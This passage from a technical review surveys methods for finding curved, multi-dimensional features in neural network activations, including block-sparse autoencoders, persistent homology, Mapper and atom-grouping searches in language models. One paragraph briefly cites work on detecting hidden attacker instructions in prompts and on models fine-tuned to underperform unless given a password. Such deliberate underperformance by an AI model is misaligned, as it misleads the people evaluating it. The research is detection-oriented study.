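The third step ignores the sign of the couplings because a strong coupling can indicate a shared shape whether it is positive or negative. Atoms that capture a shape are active together, so their couplings are positive, while atoms that tile it exclude one another, so their couplings are negative. Dilution produces mixed signs and no clean communities, so the PCA check is necessary.

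Suppose four atoms tile a ring, each covering a quarter of it. The ring is present in a twelfth of the inputs, so each atom is active in 1 input out of 48. Two unrelated atoms with that frequency would be active together in about 434 of every million inputs, but two of these four are never active together. Their ordinary correlation is still only −0.02, because both atoms are off most of the time. The Ising coupling depends on the odds ratio, so it is strongly negative when two atoms are never active together.

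On the benchmark, the communities matched the planted shapes most cleanly at budgets of about 8 to 16 active atoms, close to the ten or so coordinates in each input. Shapes shared atoms at smaller budgets, and their groups split into fragments at larger ones. An SAE tuned for the best capture score would therefore probably give worse groups. Reconstructing from the groups recovered all eight types of shape without labels. The computation grows quickly with the number of atoms, because the couplings to fit increase from 130,816 with 512 atoms to 537 million with the 32,768 atoms of the SAE that Bhalla and colleagues later searched in a language model.

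### Switching whole blocks on and off

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the groups into the dictionary before training. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions and select whole blocks. The ideal version minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ‖z‖₂,₀

where ‖z‖₂,₀ is the number of blocks with any non-zero weight. Once a block is active, its weights can take any value and either sign at no extra cost. The penalty therefore limits how many features are present without affecting where a point lies on each of them.

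Fel and colleagues derive this objective from an explicit model of the data. Each feature is present with probability π, its position is then uniform in a b-dimensional ball, and the sum has Gaussian noise of variance σ². The most probable weights minimise the formula above with

λ = σ² log[(1 − π)V/π]

where V is the volume of the ball. Rare features therefore cost more to switch on.

The penalty must also ignore the choice of axes inside a block. Any set of perpendicular axes describes the same subspace, and if Q rotates them, then

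z_g D_g = (z_g Qᵀ)(Q D_g)

Here z_g holds block g's weights and D_g its directions. The rotation changes both but doesn't move the point. It can also change the usual SAE penalty, the sum of absolute weights. For a point of length 1 in a block of four, this sum ranges from 1 to 2 depending on the axes. The same effect made a third atom worthwhile in the plane. Only the length of z_g is the same for every choice of axes, so a block penalty that doesn't depend on the axes can depend only on that length.

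Minimising the ideal objective exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues tried three approximations:

- The vanilla version learns a separate encoder and decoder, and keeps a fixed number of blocks with the longest weight vectors.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way but makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the decoder's own directions, times one learned scale factor, as the encoder.
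- The group lasso version subtracts a threshold from each block's length, switches off any block whose length falls to zero, and penalises the sum of the lengths.

Fel and colleagues planted 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half were single directions and half were curved shapes of the kinds in the earlier benchmark. The features' spans total about 237 dimensions, more than the 128 available, so this test does involve superposition. Each input again summed four features, without noise. For each planted feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that block alone reconstructed (R²). They gave the ordinary SAE as many atoms for each feature as there were dimensions in the feature's span. They also computed an upper limit for the score with an oracle that was given the correct subspaces and which ones were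 active.

| Method | R² as published | R² after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | – |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary SAE (TopK) | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The SAE in this comparison could use negative weights, so the sign restriction does not explain its low score. SAEs are well suited to single directions, which made up half the features, so its average on the curved shapes was probably well below 0.53.

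SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026, also uses multi-dimensional units. It shrinks negative values and chooses which units to activate across a whole batch of inputs. Fel and colleagues raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85 by removing the shrinking and choosing units separately for each input.

The mixture of factor analysers, which Shafran and colleagues used to divide activations into regions, assumes that each activation comes from a single region. When several regions fit, it returns a weighted average of them, with weights that sum to one. This average can't reproduce a sum, since the average of two vectors u and v is half as long as u + v. Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces the method had learned, picked the few that best fitted each input, and solved for their contributions jointly. The rise to 0.88 shows that the subspaces were mostly usable, though Fel and colleagues call the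 repair a heuristic because it contradicts the model that produced the subspaces.

### Wider features and narrower blocks

Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar method, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), for language models. It also keeps the blocks with the longest weight vectors, and it adds a penalty that pushes each block to use fewer dimensions. They prove that for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses one block that spans the feature's whole subspace, provided the blocks are wide enough to hold the feature and the penalty is small enough. If two blocks shared the sphere, each block's share would still vary in every direction, so each would need all the dimensions and the penalty would apply twice. The proof does not extend to sums of features.

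They did test sums, using 256 features that each spanned 1 to 16 dimensions of a 768-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of four features, plus noise with 1% of the signal's average squared length. They compared SASA with a TopK SAE at two limits, 64 and 32 weights per input, and switched off SASA's rank penalty to isolate the effect of block width. The table gives the average number of atoms or blocks per feature and, in brackets, the share of the feature's variance that the model explained.

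| Span dimension | SAE, 64 weights | SAE, 32 weights | SASA, blocks of 16 (64 weights) | SASA, blocks of 8 (32 weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 (99.5%) | 2.0 (99.6%) | 1.0 (97.8%) | 1.0 (91.6%) |
| 4 | 8.1 (98.1%) | 8.0 (98.5%) | 1.0 (98.9%) | 1.0 (96.0%) |
| 8 | 17.9 (96.6%) | 15.0 (96.7%) | 1.0 (98.4%) | 1.0 (97.6%) |
| 12 | 25.9 (94.6%) | 22.7 (94.3%) | 1.0 (97.8%) | 2.0 (84.1%) |
| 16 | 31.8 (92.6%) | 646.8 (47.1%) | 1.2 (95.6%) | 2.1 (83.0%) |

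With 64 weights, the SAE used about two atoms per dimension, as expected if each axis needs one atom for positive values and another for negative ones. The number of atoms grew far more slowly than the exponential covering bound because 64 weights were enough to activate every dimension of a feature. With 32 weights, an input containing a 16-dimensional feature could easily need more coordinates than the SAE had. The SAE then spread the feature over hundreds of atoms and still explained less than half its variance.

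SASA performed much better, but with blocks of eight it split each of the 12- and 16-dimensional features between two blocks. A user who did not already know the planted features would need another step, perhaps the Ising method, to join those blocks.

When blocks are too wide, their effective rank can overstate a feature's dimension. In another test, Dalili and Mahdavi planted features of one to eight dimensions and gave SASA ten-dimensional blocks. Without the rank penalty, the blocks that matched one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 7.1. The penalty lowered that to 4.2, while the blocks that matched eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9. Even with the penalty, a block with an effective rank of four may therefore hold a one-dimensional feature.

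### Cases missing from the planted data

No curved shape in either collection has an intrinsic dimension above two. Fel and colleagues' shapes span at most three dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues list their torus as spanning four, but the coordinates they print describe an ordinary doughnut, which spans three. Dalili and Mahdavi went up to 16 dimensions, but they scored only whether a model found the right subspace, so a filled simplex and a round cloud in the same four dimensions would count as the same answer. A method could therefore do well on all these tests without recovering a curved shape that needs four dimensions.

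Block width matters most for such shapes. The closed curve with b = 2a needs a block of four, and blocks of two would split it into two separate circles. Conversely, if two independent rings are always present together, a block of four can hold both while counting as only one active block, and the result looks like a single torus. Fel and colleagues chose each method's settings by scoring them against the known answer. The best vanilla version used blocks of four and kept four of them active, exactly the number of features in each input. Real activations have no known answer to score against, and wider blocks always improve reconstruction.

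In all these tests, features also occur independently of one another and equally often, which is unrealistic for language. Some synthetic tests have more realistic statistics, but their planted features are single directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides more than 16,000 features, some of which are correlated or arranged in hierarchies, and a few of which are far more common than the rest. Shi and colleagues describe a test with similarly uneven frequencies, in which SAEs explained 71% of the variance but matched only 7% to 9% of the planted directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a null result for planted features where one can be active only if another is, and attributes it to SAEs recovering less in practice than is possible in principle. Curved features would probably be at least as hard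 to recover under such conditions.

Fel and colleagues' comparison also favours methods that assume a sum, because they generated the data by adding shapes together. Data in which each point came from a single region would suit an unmodified mixture of factor analysers. Tests on planted data cannot determine which assumption is closer to a real network.

The scores also measure only whether a method finds the planted shapes, not whether it also reports shapes that nobody planted. Fel and colleagues match each planted feature to its best block and ignore the rest. Their best vanilla version had 256 blocks for 128 features, so at least half of its blocks had no effect on the score, whatever shapes they contained.

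## Persistent homology applied to trained networks

A few tasks are simple enough that one can derive the geometry of a trained network's solution. This gives a known answer for real activations, not just for planted data, which no network produced. The best-studied of these tasks is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to n − 1, and has to return their sum, wrapping around to 0 after n − 1 as on a clock.

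### A torus in a network that adds

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied networks trained on this task with n = 59. Such networks place the numbers on rings. On a ring of frequency f, the number a sits at the angle θ(a) = 2πfa/n, so the numbers from 0 to 58 go round the ring f times. A first-layer neuron of that frequency has, before its nonlinear step, a value close to

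cos(θ(a) + φ) + cos(θ(b) + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants fixed by training. Expanding the cosines gives a weighted sum of cos θ(a), sin θ(a), cos θ(b) and sin θ(b), which are the coordinates of the four-dimensional torus that PCA could not rank. If φ and ψ vary independently from neuron to neuron, the activations of all the neurons with that frequency form this torus. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the activations depend only on cos θ(a) + cos θ(b) and sin θ(a) + sin θ(b), and they fill a flat disc.

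The researchers compared four designs. One concatenates the vectors for a and b, which should keep the two rings apart and produce the torus. Another adds the vectors, which should produce the disc. The other two pass the vectors through an attention layer. Zhong and colleagues had argued in 2023 that these two attention designs learn different algorithms, and that one of them puts the sum directly on a circle.

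Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed Betti numbers from all 3,481 input pairs for 100 training runs of each one-, two- and three-layer network. In the first layer, the end-to-end design gave a torus and the other three mostly gave a disc. PCA results were consistent with this in the examples they plotted. The first four components each explained about 25% of the variance for the torus, and the first two explained more than 99% for the disc.

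In later layers the torus turned into a circle, which is the shape of the correct answers. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) had already tracked Betti numbers from layer to layer in this way. A continuous map with a continuous inverse preserves Betti numbers, as *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (2022) notes, so the torus can become a circle only if the layers merge different points. Addition requires this merging because 59 input pairs share each sum.

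This is good evidence that persistent homology can identify a shape with a span dimension of four in a trained network. However, the shape's intrinsic dimension is only two, and it counts as two separate features because every a occurs equally often with every b.

The researchers also helped the algorithm by first grouping the neurons by frequency, using a Fourier transform that requires the values of a and b for every input. Without that step, persistent homology can give the wrong answer even if there is no noise. For example, a network might place each of the 59 numbers on two rings of equal size, with frequencies 1 and 8. One number determines each point, so the points lie on a closed curve, which has one loop. But the nearest neighbours of a are a + 7 and a − 7, because moving by 7 changes the position on both rings only slightly, and the 59 points spread over the whole torus about as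 evenly as an 8 × 8 grid. For rings of radius 1 and thresholds between 0.98 and 1.27, the Vietoris–Rips complex is an exact triangulation of a torus, so the algorithm finds two loops and a void instead of one loop.

Two studies have used persistent homology to examine grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has memorised its training set. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026), with n = 197, the persistence of the longest loop among the number embeddings rose from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35 when the network began to generalise. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar jump, well above the level for a random point cloud, and calls it mathematical proof that the circle seen in PCA plots is real. The jump shows that the loop is not an artefact of projection, but the longest loop alone cannot distinguish a circle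 from a torus, which also has long loops.

Automated counts also went wrong at the output. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found many discs there, but every one they checked by hand had a small hole that persistent homology had missed. Small holes are expected in the designs that start from a disc, because the sum of two points on a ring of radius 1 has length 2|cos((θ(a) − θ(b))/2)|, so pairs on opposite sides of the ring land near the centre.

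Theory also predicts the geometry of networks trained on hidden Markov models, but the predicted shapes are simplices, which have no holes to count.

### The Klein bottle in photographs

In 2008, Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues found a Klein bottle in data from photographs. A three-dimensional plot cannot show this surface without making it pass through itself, because the surface needs a fourth dimension. *From Loops to Klein Bottles* describes the data as 3 × 3 patches of pixels, each a vector of nine brightness values. The collection left out nearly uniform patches, which would have dominated the data, and the Klein bottle appeared in its densest part.

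The surface has a simple formula. Let x and y be the position within the patch, and let

brightness = q cos β + q² sin β, with q = x cos α + y sin α

The angle α sets the direction of the pattern. The patch is an edge, dark on one side and light on the other, when β = 0, and a dark line when β = 90°. Turning an edge by 180° swaps its dark and light sides, but a line looks the same. So after α goes through half a turn, the same patches return with β replaced by 180° − β. If we carry the circle of β values through this half turn and join it to itself in reverse, we get a Klein bottle rather than the torus we would get without the reversal.

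The formula combines five functions (x, y, x², xy and y²), so the surface spans five of the nine dimensions, though its intrinsic dimension is two. Its homology is the same as a torus's when computed modulo 2, but modulo 3 it has only one loop and no void.

This is probably the best example of topology finding something that a plot could not show. But Carlsson and colleagues got the Klein bottle from a theoretical model of the dense patches and used persistent homology only to check it. The void was also the weaker part of the evidence, since lecture notes from LTCC, a London graduate programme in mathematics, describe the barcodes for voids as more volatile. The same notes describe a control in which photographers tilted the camera by 45 degrees. The extra loops followed true vertical and horizontal instead of the rows of pixels, so the pixel grid had not created them.

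### Grid cells, from recording to barcode

Neuroscientists have carried out the most complete version of the procedure on living neurons. Grid cells in a rat's brain fire at regularly spaced places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Theory predicts that the joint activity of many such cells lies on a torus, because the pattern repeats in two directions. Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this in four steps:

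1. They selected cells whose lattices had the same spacing and orientation.
2. They used PCA to reduce the cells' activity at each moment to six dimensions.
3. They computed the barcode, which draws each hole as a bar from its birth to its death. A torus should give four long bars, for its one piece, two loops and one void.
4. They shifted each cell's recording in time by a random amount and repeated the analysis. The shifts leave every cell's own firing pattern intact but destroy the coordination between cells. A bar counts only if it is longer than those from the shuffled data.

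The real recordings passed the test. Six dimensions are enough because an idealised triangular lattice is a sum of three waves, each contributing a cosine and a sine. The third wave's phase follows from the other two, so the torus has an intrinsic dimension of two, although its span dimension is six.

A square lattice needs only two waves and spans four dimensions, but in simulations in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, square lattices still produced barcodes similar to those from real data. If the simulated cells' activity oscillated, moving their firing places by up to 10–15% of the lattice spacing did little harm to the barcode, but with larger shifts the torus suddenly disappeared from it.

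Four long bars do not prove that a shape is a torus, because other shapes can produce them too. For example, a sphere's surface touching two separate rings also has one piece, two loops and a void. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* lists the conditions under which homology determines a surface. The shape must be two-dimensional around every point, have no boundary or singular points, and be orientable, which excludes the Klein bottle. Checking these conditions requires local estimates of dimension as well as a barcode.

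The first step is the hardest to copy in an artificial network, because researchers recognise grid cells by mapping where each one fires, and few features of a language model have such a map. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* tries to avoid this dependence by selecting neurons without reference to the animal's task. Its title indicates that the torus can appear even when the behaviour is one-dimensional.

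### Mapper

Mapper, another topological method, replaces the barcode with a graph that a person can read:

1. Give every point a number, such as the length of its activation vector.
2. Cut the range of that number into overlapping intervals.
3. Cluster the points in each interval, using their distances in the original space.
4. Draw one node for each cluster, and connect two nodes if their clusters share points.

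For a ring, with height as the number and three intervals, the top and bottom intervals each give one cluster, and the middle one gives two, for the left and right sides. The graph has four nodes joined in a loop, so it preserves the ring. For the torus in four dimensions, with cos a as the number, each cluster contains the whole circle of b values, and the graph is the same four-node loop. A Mapper graph can show a torus as a ring, depending on the number chosen in the first step.

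Carlsson and Gabrielsson applied Mapper to the filters of VGG16, an image classifier. Each filter slice is a 3 × 3 grid of weights, so it lies in the same nine-dimensional space as the image patches. In the first two layers, the densest filters formed a ring of edge detectors, like the patches with β = 0 or 180°. Later layers added detectors for lines, bull's-eyes and crossings. In a smaller network, the ring appeared after about 200 training steps. A ring in the weights describes which patterns a layer responds to, but it does not determine the shape of the activations for any particular set of inputs.

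The main tool for activations is TopoAct, which draws a Mapper graph of one layer so that a user can explore its branches and loops. TopoBERT does the same for word representations in the language model BERT, and its graphs show how fine-tuning reorganises them. Purvine and colleagues applied persistent homology and Mapper to convolutional networks. They found that distances between persistence diagrams reflected differences between layers, and that Mapper graphs showed related image classes branching apart. A person interprets the Mapper graph in each case, so Mapper supports visual inspection but doesn't replace it.

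Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, used persistent homology to study how classifiers separate classes, applying it to the activations without reducing their dimension. They tracked only connected components, arguing that a loop describes the shape of one class's point cloud and has no bearing on whether the class is separate from the others.

### Barcode statistics in language models

Recent studies of language models mostly use persistent homology to compare conditions. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts containing an attacker's hidden instructions, in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each point was the activation at a prompt's last token. For each layer and condition, they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 points, computed components and loops, and summarised every barcode in 41 statistics, such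 as the average birth and death.

A simple classifier using these statistics separated the two conditions perfectly in all six models. Point clouds from attacked prompts had components that merged later, and usually had fewer, longer-lasting loops. In the largest model, however, the number of loops went up in some layers and down in others, and in two other models one of the loop patterns reversed in layer 32. Fay and colleagues call the overall pattern "topological compression". They saw similar effects in two models they had fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

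The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The test set contains about 62,000 examples, but 64 subsamples of 4,096 require 262,144 draws for each condition. The subsamples must therefore overlap heavily, and the classifier's training and test data share many activations. Each barcode also summarises thousands of prompts, whereas the linear methods that Fay and colleagues used for comparison classified one activation at a time. Even so, the best linear method was at least 99.5% accurate in all five layers of Mistral 7B that they report.

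A barcode statistic that separates two conditions does not identify a shape. The most informative statistic was the average death of the components. These deaths are the edge lengths of the shortest tree that connects all the points, so their average measures how far apart neighbouring points are. If one of two featureless Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions were 1% wider than the other, distances in the wider cloud would be 1% longer on average. With 4,096 points per sample, the average death would separate the clouds almost perfectly, even though neither has any topology worth reporting. Fay and colleagues do not try to interpret the loops they count.

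Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both, and used the same 41 statistics to track them during training. At each checkpoint they ran 750 prompts and again used the last token. They handled the overlapping subsamples more carefully, averaging them instead of treating them as independent observations. They measured change as the Wasserstein distance between successive loop diagrams, which is the total distance the holes have to move to turn one diagram into the next.

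Most of the change came early. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training objective, the first third of training contained a larger share of the movement than it did with the checkpoints in random order. Simple measures such as the average distance between points showed the same early burst but soon returned to their baseline, while the loop distance stayed higher. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology tracks a continuing reorganisation that the simple measures miss. The loop distance could also have stayed higher because many short-lived loops each moved a little, since the Wasserstein distance adds up all of these movements.

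Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, built a point cloud for each question, with one point per token, to detect questions that are ambiguous or lack necessary information. They reduced the dimension of each cloud, then computed seven statistics of its components and loops. Across eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, a classifier using these statistics separated clear questions from ill-posed ones with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 78.6%. A classifier using the activations of seven selected neurons averaged 75.5%, but did better in three of the eight models. On a harder task with nine categories, the topological classifier averaged 39.4% and the neuron classifier averaged 36.6%.

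A short question may have only a dozen or so tokens, so any loop in its point cloud is based on very few points. The statistics can also depend on the number of tokens. In the nine-way data, the category of questions that contradict examples in the prompt stood out clearly. Those prompts are probably longer than the others, and that alone might explain the difference.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour. For each ill-posed question, they found training questions with similar barcode statistics, including some the model had handled well and some it had handled badly. They then added the difference between the two groups' average activations to the model's own activations. In two models, this produced acceptable responses to 56% of questions on one dataset and 47% on the other, compared with 22% and 33% for a baseline that used one fixed direction on seven neurons. However,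 the barcodes only determined which examples to average. Showing that topology contributed to the improvement would require a comparison with examples chosen in some other way, such as by distance between activations.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, analyzed a model's written reasoning rather than its activations. They converted each step into a vector with a separate text-embedding model and added a code for the step's position. They compared plain chains of steps with methods that let the model branch into a tree or connect steps in a graph. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 67% for chains, 75.5% for trees and 79% for graphs, and the average number of loops was 0.08, 0.27 and 0.70, respectively.

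These loop counts are hard to interpret because the position codes differ between the three methods. The codes describe a chain, a tree or a graph, so they may account for some of the difference in topology. Li and colleagues also looked for voids and almost never found a stable one.

| Subject | One point is | Highest holes computed | Dimension reduced first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One pair of inputs | Voids | Neurons grouped by frequency |
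| Grid cells | One moment in time | Voids | Yes, to six |
| Classes in classifiers | One input | None (components only) | No |
| Hidden instructions | One prompt | Loops | No |
| Fine-tuning | One prompt | Loops | No |
| Ill-posed questions | One token | Loops | Yes |
| Chains of thought | One written step | Voids, almost none stable | No |

Only one of the four language-model studies went beyond components and loops, and only one reduced the dimension first. In both cases where persistent homology identified a surface from neural activity, the researchers had first isolated the relevant neurons and had a predicted shape to test. A study that stops at loops cannot distinguish the surface of a sphere, which has no loops, from a filled ball, or a torus from a figure of eight. None of the seven studies reports a hole of dimension three or higher.

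## Searches in language models that group sparse autoencoder atoms

An SAE splits each of a language model's activations into a few atoms. If a program can work out which atoms belong to the same shape, it can rebuild the activations from those atoms alone, which removes most of the other features. This partly substitutes for isolating the relevant neurons, which researchers did for modular addition and grid cells but nobody knows how to do in a whole language model. Researchers have searched for such groups of atoms in GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using different rules to decide which atoms belong together.

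### Atoms that point in similar directions

Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions. Their ten-atom test showed that an SAE with more atoms than it needs spreads them around a ring. Neighbouring atoms then have a high cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). A chain of similar neighbours connects atoms on opposite sides of the ring.

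For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 into 1,000 groups. Their Mistral 7B SAEs had 65,536 atoms each, too many for that method, so they connected each atom to its two most similar atoms, dropped connections with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a group. This produced about 2,700 groups of 2 to 1,000 atoms for layer 8. The cutoff had to be intermediate because a low one merged all the atoms into a single group and a high one left every atom on its own.

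They then rebuilt the activations from each group's atoms, leaving out inputs that activated none of them, and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2 they found rings for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, where they looked through about 2,000 groups, they found only the days and the months. Some details of these rings were convincing, such as the word "weekend" falling between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

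### Scoring the groups

An automated search should not depend on someone looking through thousands of plots, so Engels and colleagues also scored the GPT-2 groups with the two indices that relax their definition of irreducibility. Let f be a rebuilt activation, projected onto two principal components. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(u; v)

where u and v are the two coordinates after a rotation, I is their mutual information, and the minimum is over all rotations. The mixture index is

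M(f) = max P(|w·f + c| < ε √E[(w·f + c)²])

where the maximum is over all directions w and offsets c. It is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band, with ε = 0.1 setting the width. They ranked the groups by (1 − M) × S, so a high rank requires a low M and a high S.

A round Gaussian cloud scores zero because its coordinates are independent, which makes S zero, even though its fullest band holds only 8% of the points. Two crossed lines have an M of at least 0.5, because a band along one line holds all of that line's points. A ring scores well on both indices because its fullest band, which lies along the edge, holds 22% of the points, and no rotation makes its coordinates independent.

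The days ranked 9th of the 1,000 groups, the months 28th and the years 15th. Three groups picked at random would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, so the score clearly responds to rings. But Engels and colleagues had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking only confirmed that they score well. Someone who started from the ranking would have had to recognise the three rings among the top 28 groups. When the researchers combined the indices differently, the months fell to 105th.

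They don't know why they found so few interpretable shapes. They may have failed to recognise some of the high-scoring groups, the grouping may have missed some features, or there may not be many to find. Most multi-dimensional features may also need more than two dimensions, and the score they used is poorly suited to checking that.

### Why the score stops at planes

To compute S in a plane, the program tries 1,000 rotation angles. At each angle it sorts the points into a 40 × 40 grid and calculates the mutual information from the counts. A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 angles, which is one in a plane and six in four dimensions. Trying 1,000 values for each of six angles would take 10¹⁸ trials. If the four dimensions are split into two planes, two of the angles can be ignored because they only turn the axes inside each plane, but the other four still require 10¹² trials. The grid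 would also grow from 1,600 cells to 2.56 million, most of them empty.

Engels and colleagues instead scored components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5 separately and averaged the results. This average can be misleading for a shape that spans four dimensions. If one ring of the torus is slightly larger than the other, PCA puts the larger ring in components 1 and 2 and the smaller in 3 and 4. Planes 1–2 and 3–4 then show perfect rings, while plane 2–3 shows independent coordinates and scores zero. Averaged over these three planes, the torus would get about two-thirds of a ring's score, although it is reducible by their own definition.

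The average has the opposite problem with an evenly filled simplex with five corners, which would probably score close to zero because in most planes it projects to a rounded blob whose coordinates are nearly independent. A search that ranks groups by this average would put the torus near the top and the simplex near the bottom, even though the simplex has the higher intrinsic dimension.

### Moving a point around the ring

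A model may not use a ring that appears in its activations. Engels and colleagues tested whether models do, using their questions about adding days to a weekday and similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about what guessing would produce, so the experiment could not test whether it uses the rings the researchers had found in it.

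In the two larger models, they changed the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They moved its position on the ring to that of another day or month, say from Monday to Thursday, and set everything outside the ring's plane to its average over all the questions. They then measured the model's logit (its raw score) for the old answer minus its logit for the new one, so a negative value means that the new answer scored higher. In early layers, changing the ring alone had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the new day or month. The effect faded from about layer 15, where the model copies the day or month to the final token.

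They had located those rings with a linear probe trained on the correct days. They also tried the plane that the unlabelled search found in Mistral's layer 8, using labels only to find each day's position in that plane. The table gives the average logit difference for both.

| Layer changed | Probe trained on layer 8 with labels | Plane from the unlabelled search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.58 | −2.01 |
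| 6 | 0.03 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.01 makes the new answer about seven times as likely as the old one. The labelled probe did somewhat better in layer 8. In layer 6 it left the two answers about equally likely, while the unlabelled plane still worked. Engels and colleagues take this as a hint that the SAE found a more robust feature than their probe did. The experiment is strong evidence that an unlabelled search can find a plane the model uses. But because they averaged out the rest of the activation, it shows only that the ring is enough to determine the answer, not that the model normally relies on the ring alone.

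They also placed the point at other positions in the plane, from the centre to twice the ring's radius. Mistral's answer followed the angle, as expected if the angle stores the day. To check separately for continuity, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version closer to the next. This is close to the evidence Olah asked for with his example of midnight on Tuesday.

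### Atoms with related activity

Grouping atoms by the similarity of their directions works well for rings, because each atom points in a similar direction to its neighbours. It works less well when atoms divide a shape in other ways. Bhalla and colleagues studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the activations for years form a helix. Most of the SAEs they trained had some atoms that responded to a year's last digit and others that responded to its decade. An atom for years ending in 7 and an atom for the 1980s both help to represent 1987, but there is no reason to expect them to point in similar directions.

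The researchers mapped nine shapes in this layer with labelled examples, including about 900 colours, 150 temperatures and 420 times on different days of the week. They checked how many atoms five SAE designs needed to rebuild each shape. Reconstruction kept improving as the number of atoms rose well beyond the shape's span dimension, so the SAEs had diluted the shapes instead of capturing them, which makes clean groups of atoms unlikely.

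They compared five measures of whether two atoms belong together:

- cosine similarity
- the probability that one atom is active when the other is
- the correlation between their weights
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they are active together with how often chance would predict
- the couplings of the Ising model from the planted tests

The reference set had only nine atoms, the three that a labelled analysis had ranked highest for each of three shapes (colours, days and temperature). Nine of the 36 possible pairs were within a shape. The researchers judged each measure by whether a colour-coded grid of the pairs showed three clear blocks. The Ising couplings and the conditional probabilities gave the clearest blocks, while cosine similarity and correlation did not recover them.

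The failure of cosine similarity is hard to interpret, because Engels and colleagues had used it to find the weekday ring in two other models. Bhalla and colleagues may have made the task harder by the way they chose the atoms. When they measured reconstruction, they picked atoms one at a time and removed each atom's direction from what remained to be explained, which favours atoms that point in different directions. If they chose the nine reference atoms in the same way, cosine similarity was unlikely to group them. The comparison also gives no clear reason to prefer the Ising couplings to conditional probabilities, which take far less computation.

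They searched one of these SAEs with the Ising method. The search recovered three of the nine shapes they had already mapped: temperature, colours and political bias. They do not list the days, which were also in the reference set, among the recovered shapes. The search also found one shape they had not known about, for epistemic uncertainty in scientific text. It orders passages by how much measurement error or imprecision they describe.

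The new shape shows that the method can suggest hypotheses, but the evidence for the shape is a plot. Bhalla and colleagues did not steer the model along the shape or compare it with groups of unrelated atoms. They call recovery after training "possible but unreliable", because many atoms respond to several things at once, which blurs the pattern of which atoms are active together. They regard this approach as the best available tool until someone builds better alternatives to the SAE.

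The search also found no structure with an intrinsic dimension of four. Temperature, political bias and uncertainty each vary along a line. The colours vary in hue and lightness, so their intrinsic dimension is two.

### Agents that group prompts

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automated more of the work but searched for something simpler. A user asks in plain words for features related to a topic such as Spanish. A language-model agent writes groups of prompts and runs them through the model. It then connects prompts with similar SAE activity in a neighbour graph and looks for clusters. For each labelled group, it tests which atoms are more active on that group than on the others. A language-model judge then keeps 0.2% to 4.0% of the candidates.

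The graph groups prompts rather than atoms, and the search returns single atoms, so it would list a ring as separate entries. The method also requires labels for the prompt groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave discovery without any labels to future work.

### Beliefs as points in a simplex

Uncertainty between several possibilities is a more promising place to look for a high intrinsic dimension than days, colours or temperatures, which are unlikely to have one. Results from networks trained on hidden Markov models illustrate why.

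A hidden Markov model with a few hidden states generates random text. At each step, it prints a token that depends on its current state and then may move to another state. A reader who sees only the tokens cannot be sure of the state but can track the probability of each. For example, a model might have three states, A, B and C. Each state prints its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. The model then has an 80% chance of staying in the same state and a 10% chance of moving to each of the others.

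If all three states start out equally likely, seeing the letter A raises the probability of state A to 0.80. The possible move to another state then lowers this probability to 0.66 and leaves 0.17 for each of the others. A second letter A would raise it to 0.94, while a letter B would give 0.30 for state A, 0.62 for B and 0.08 for C.

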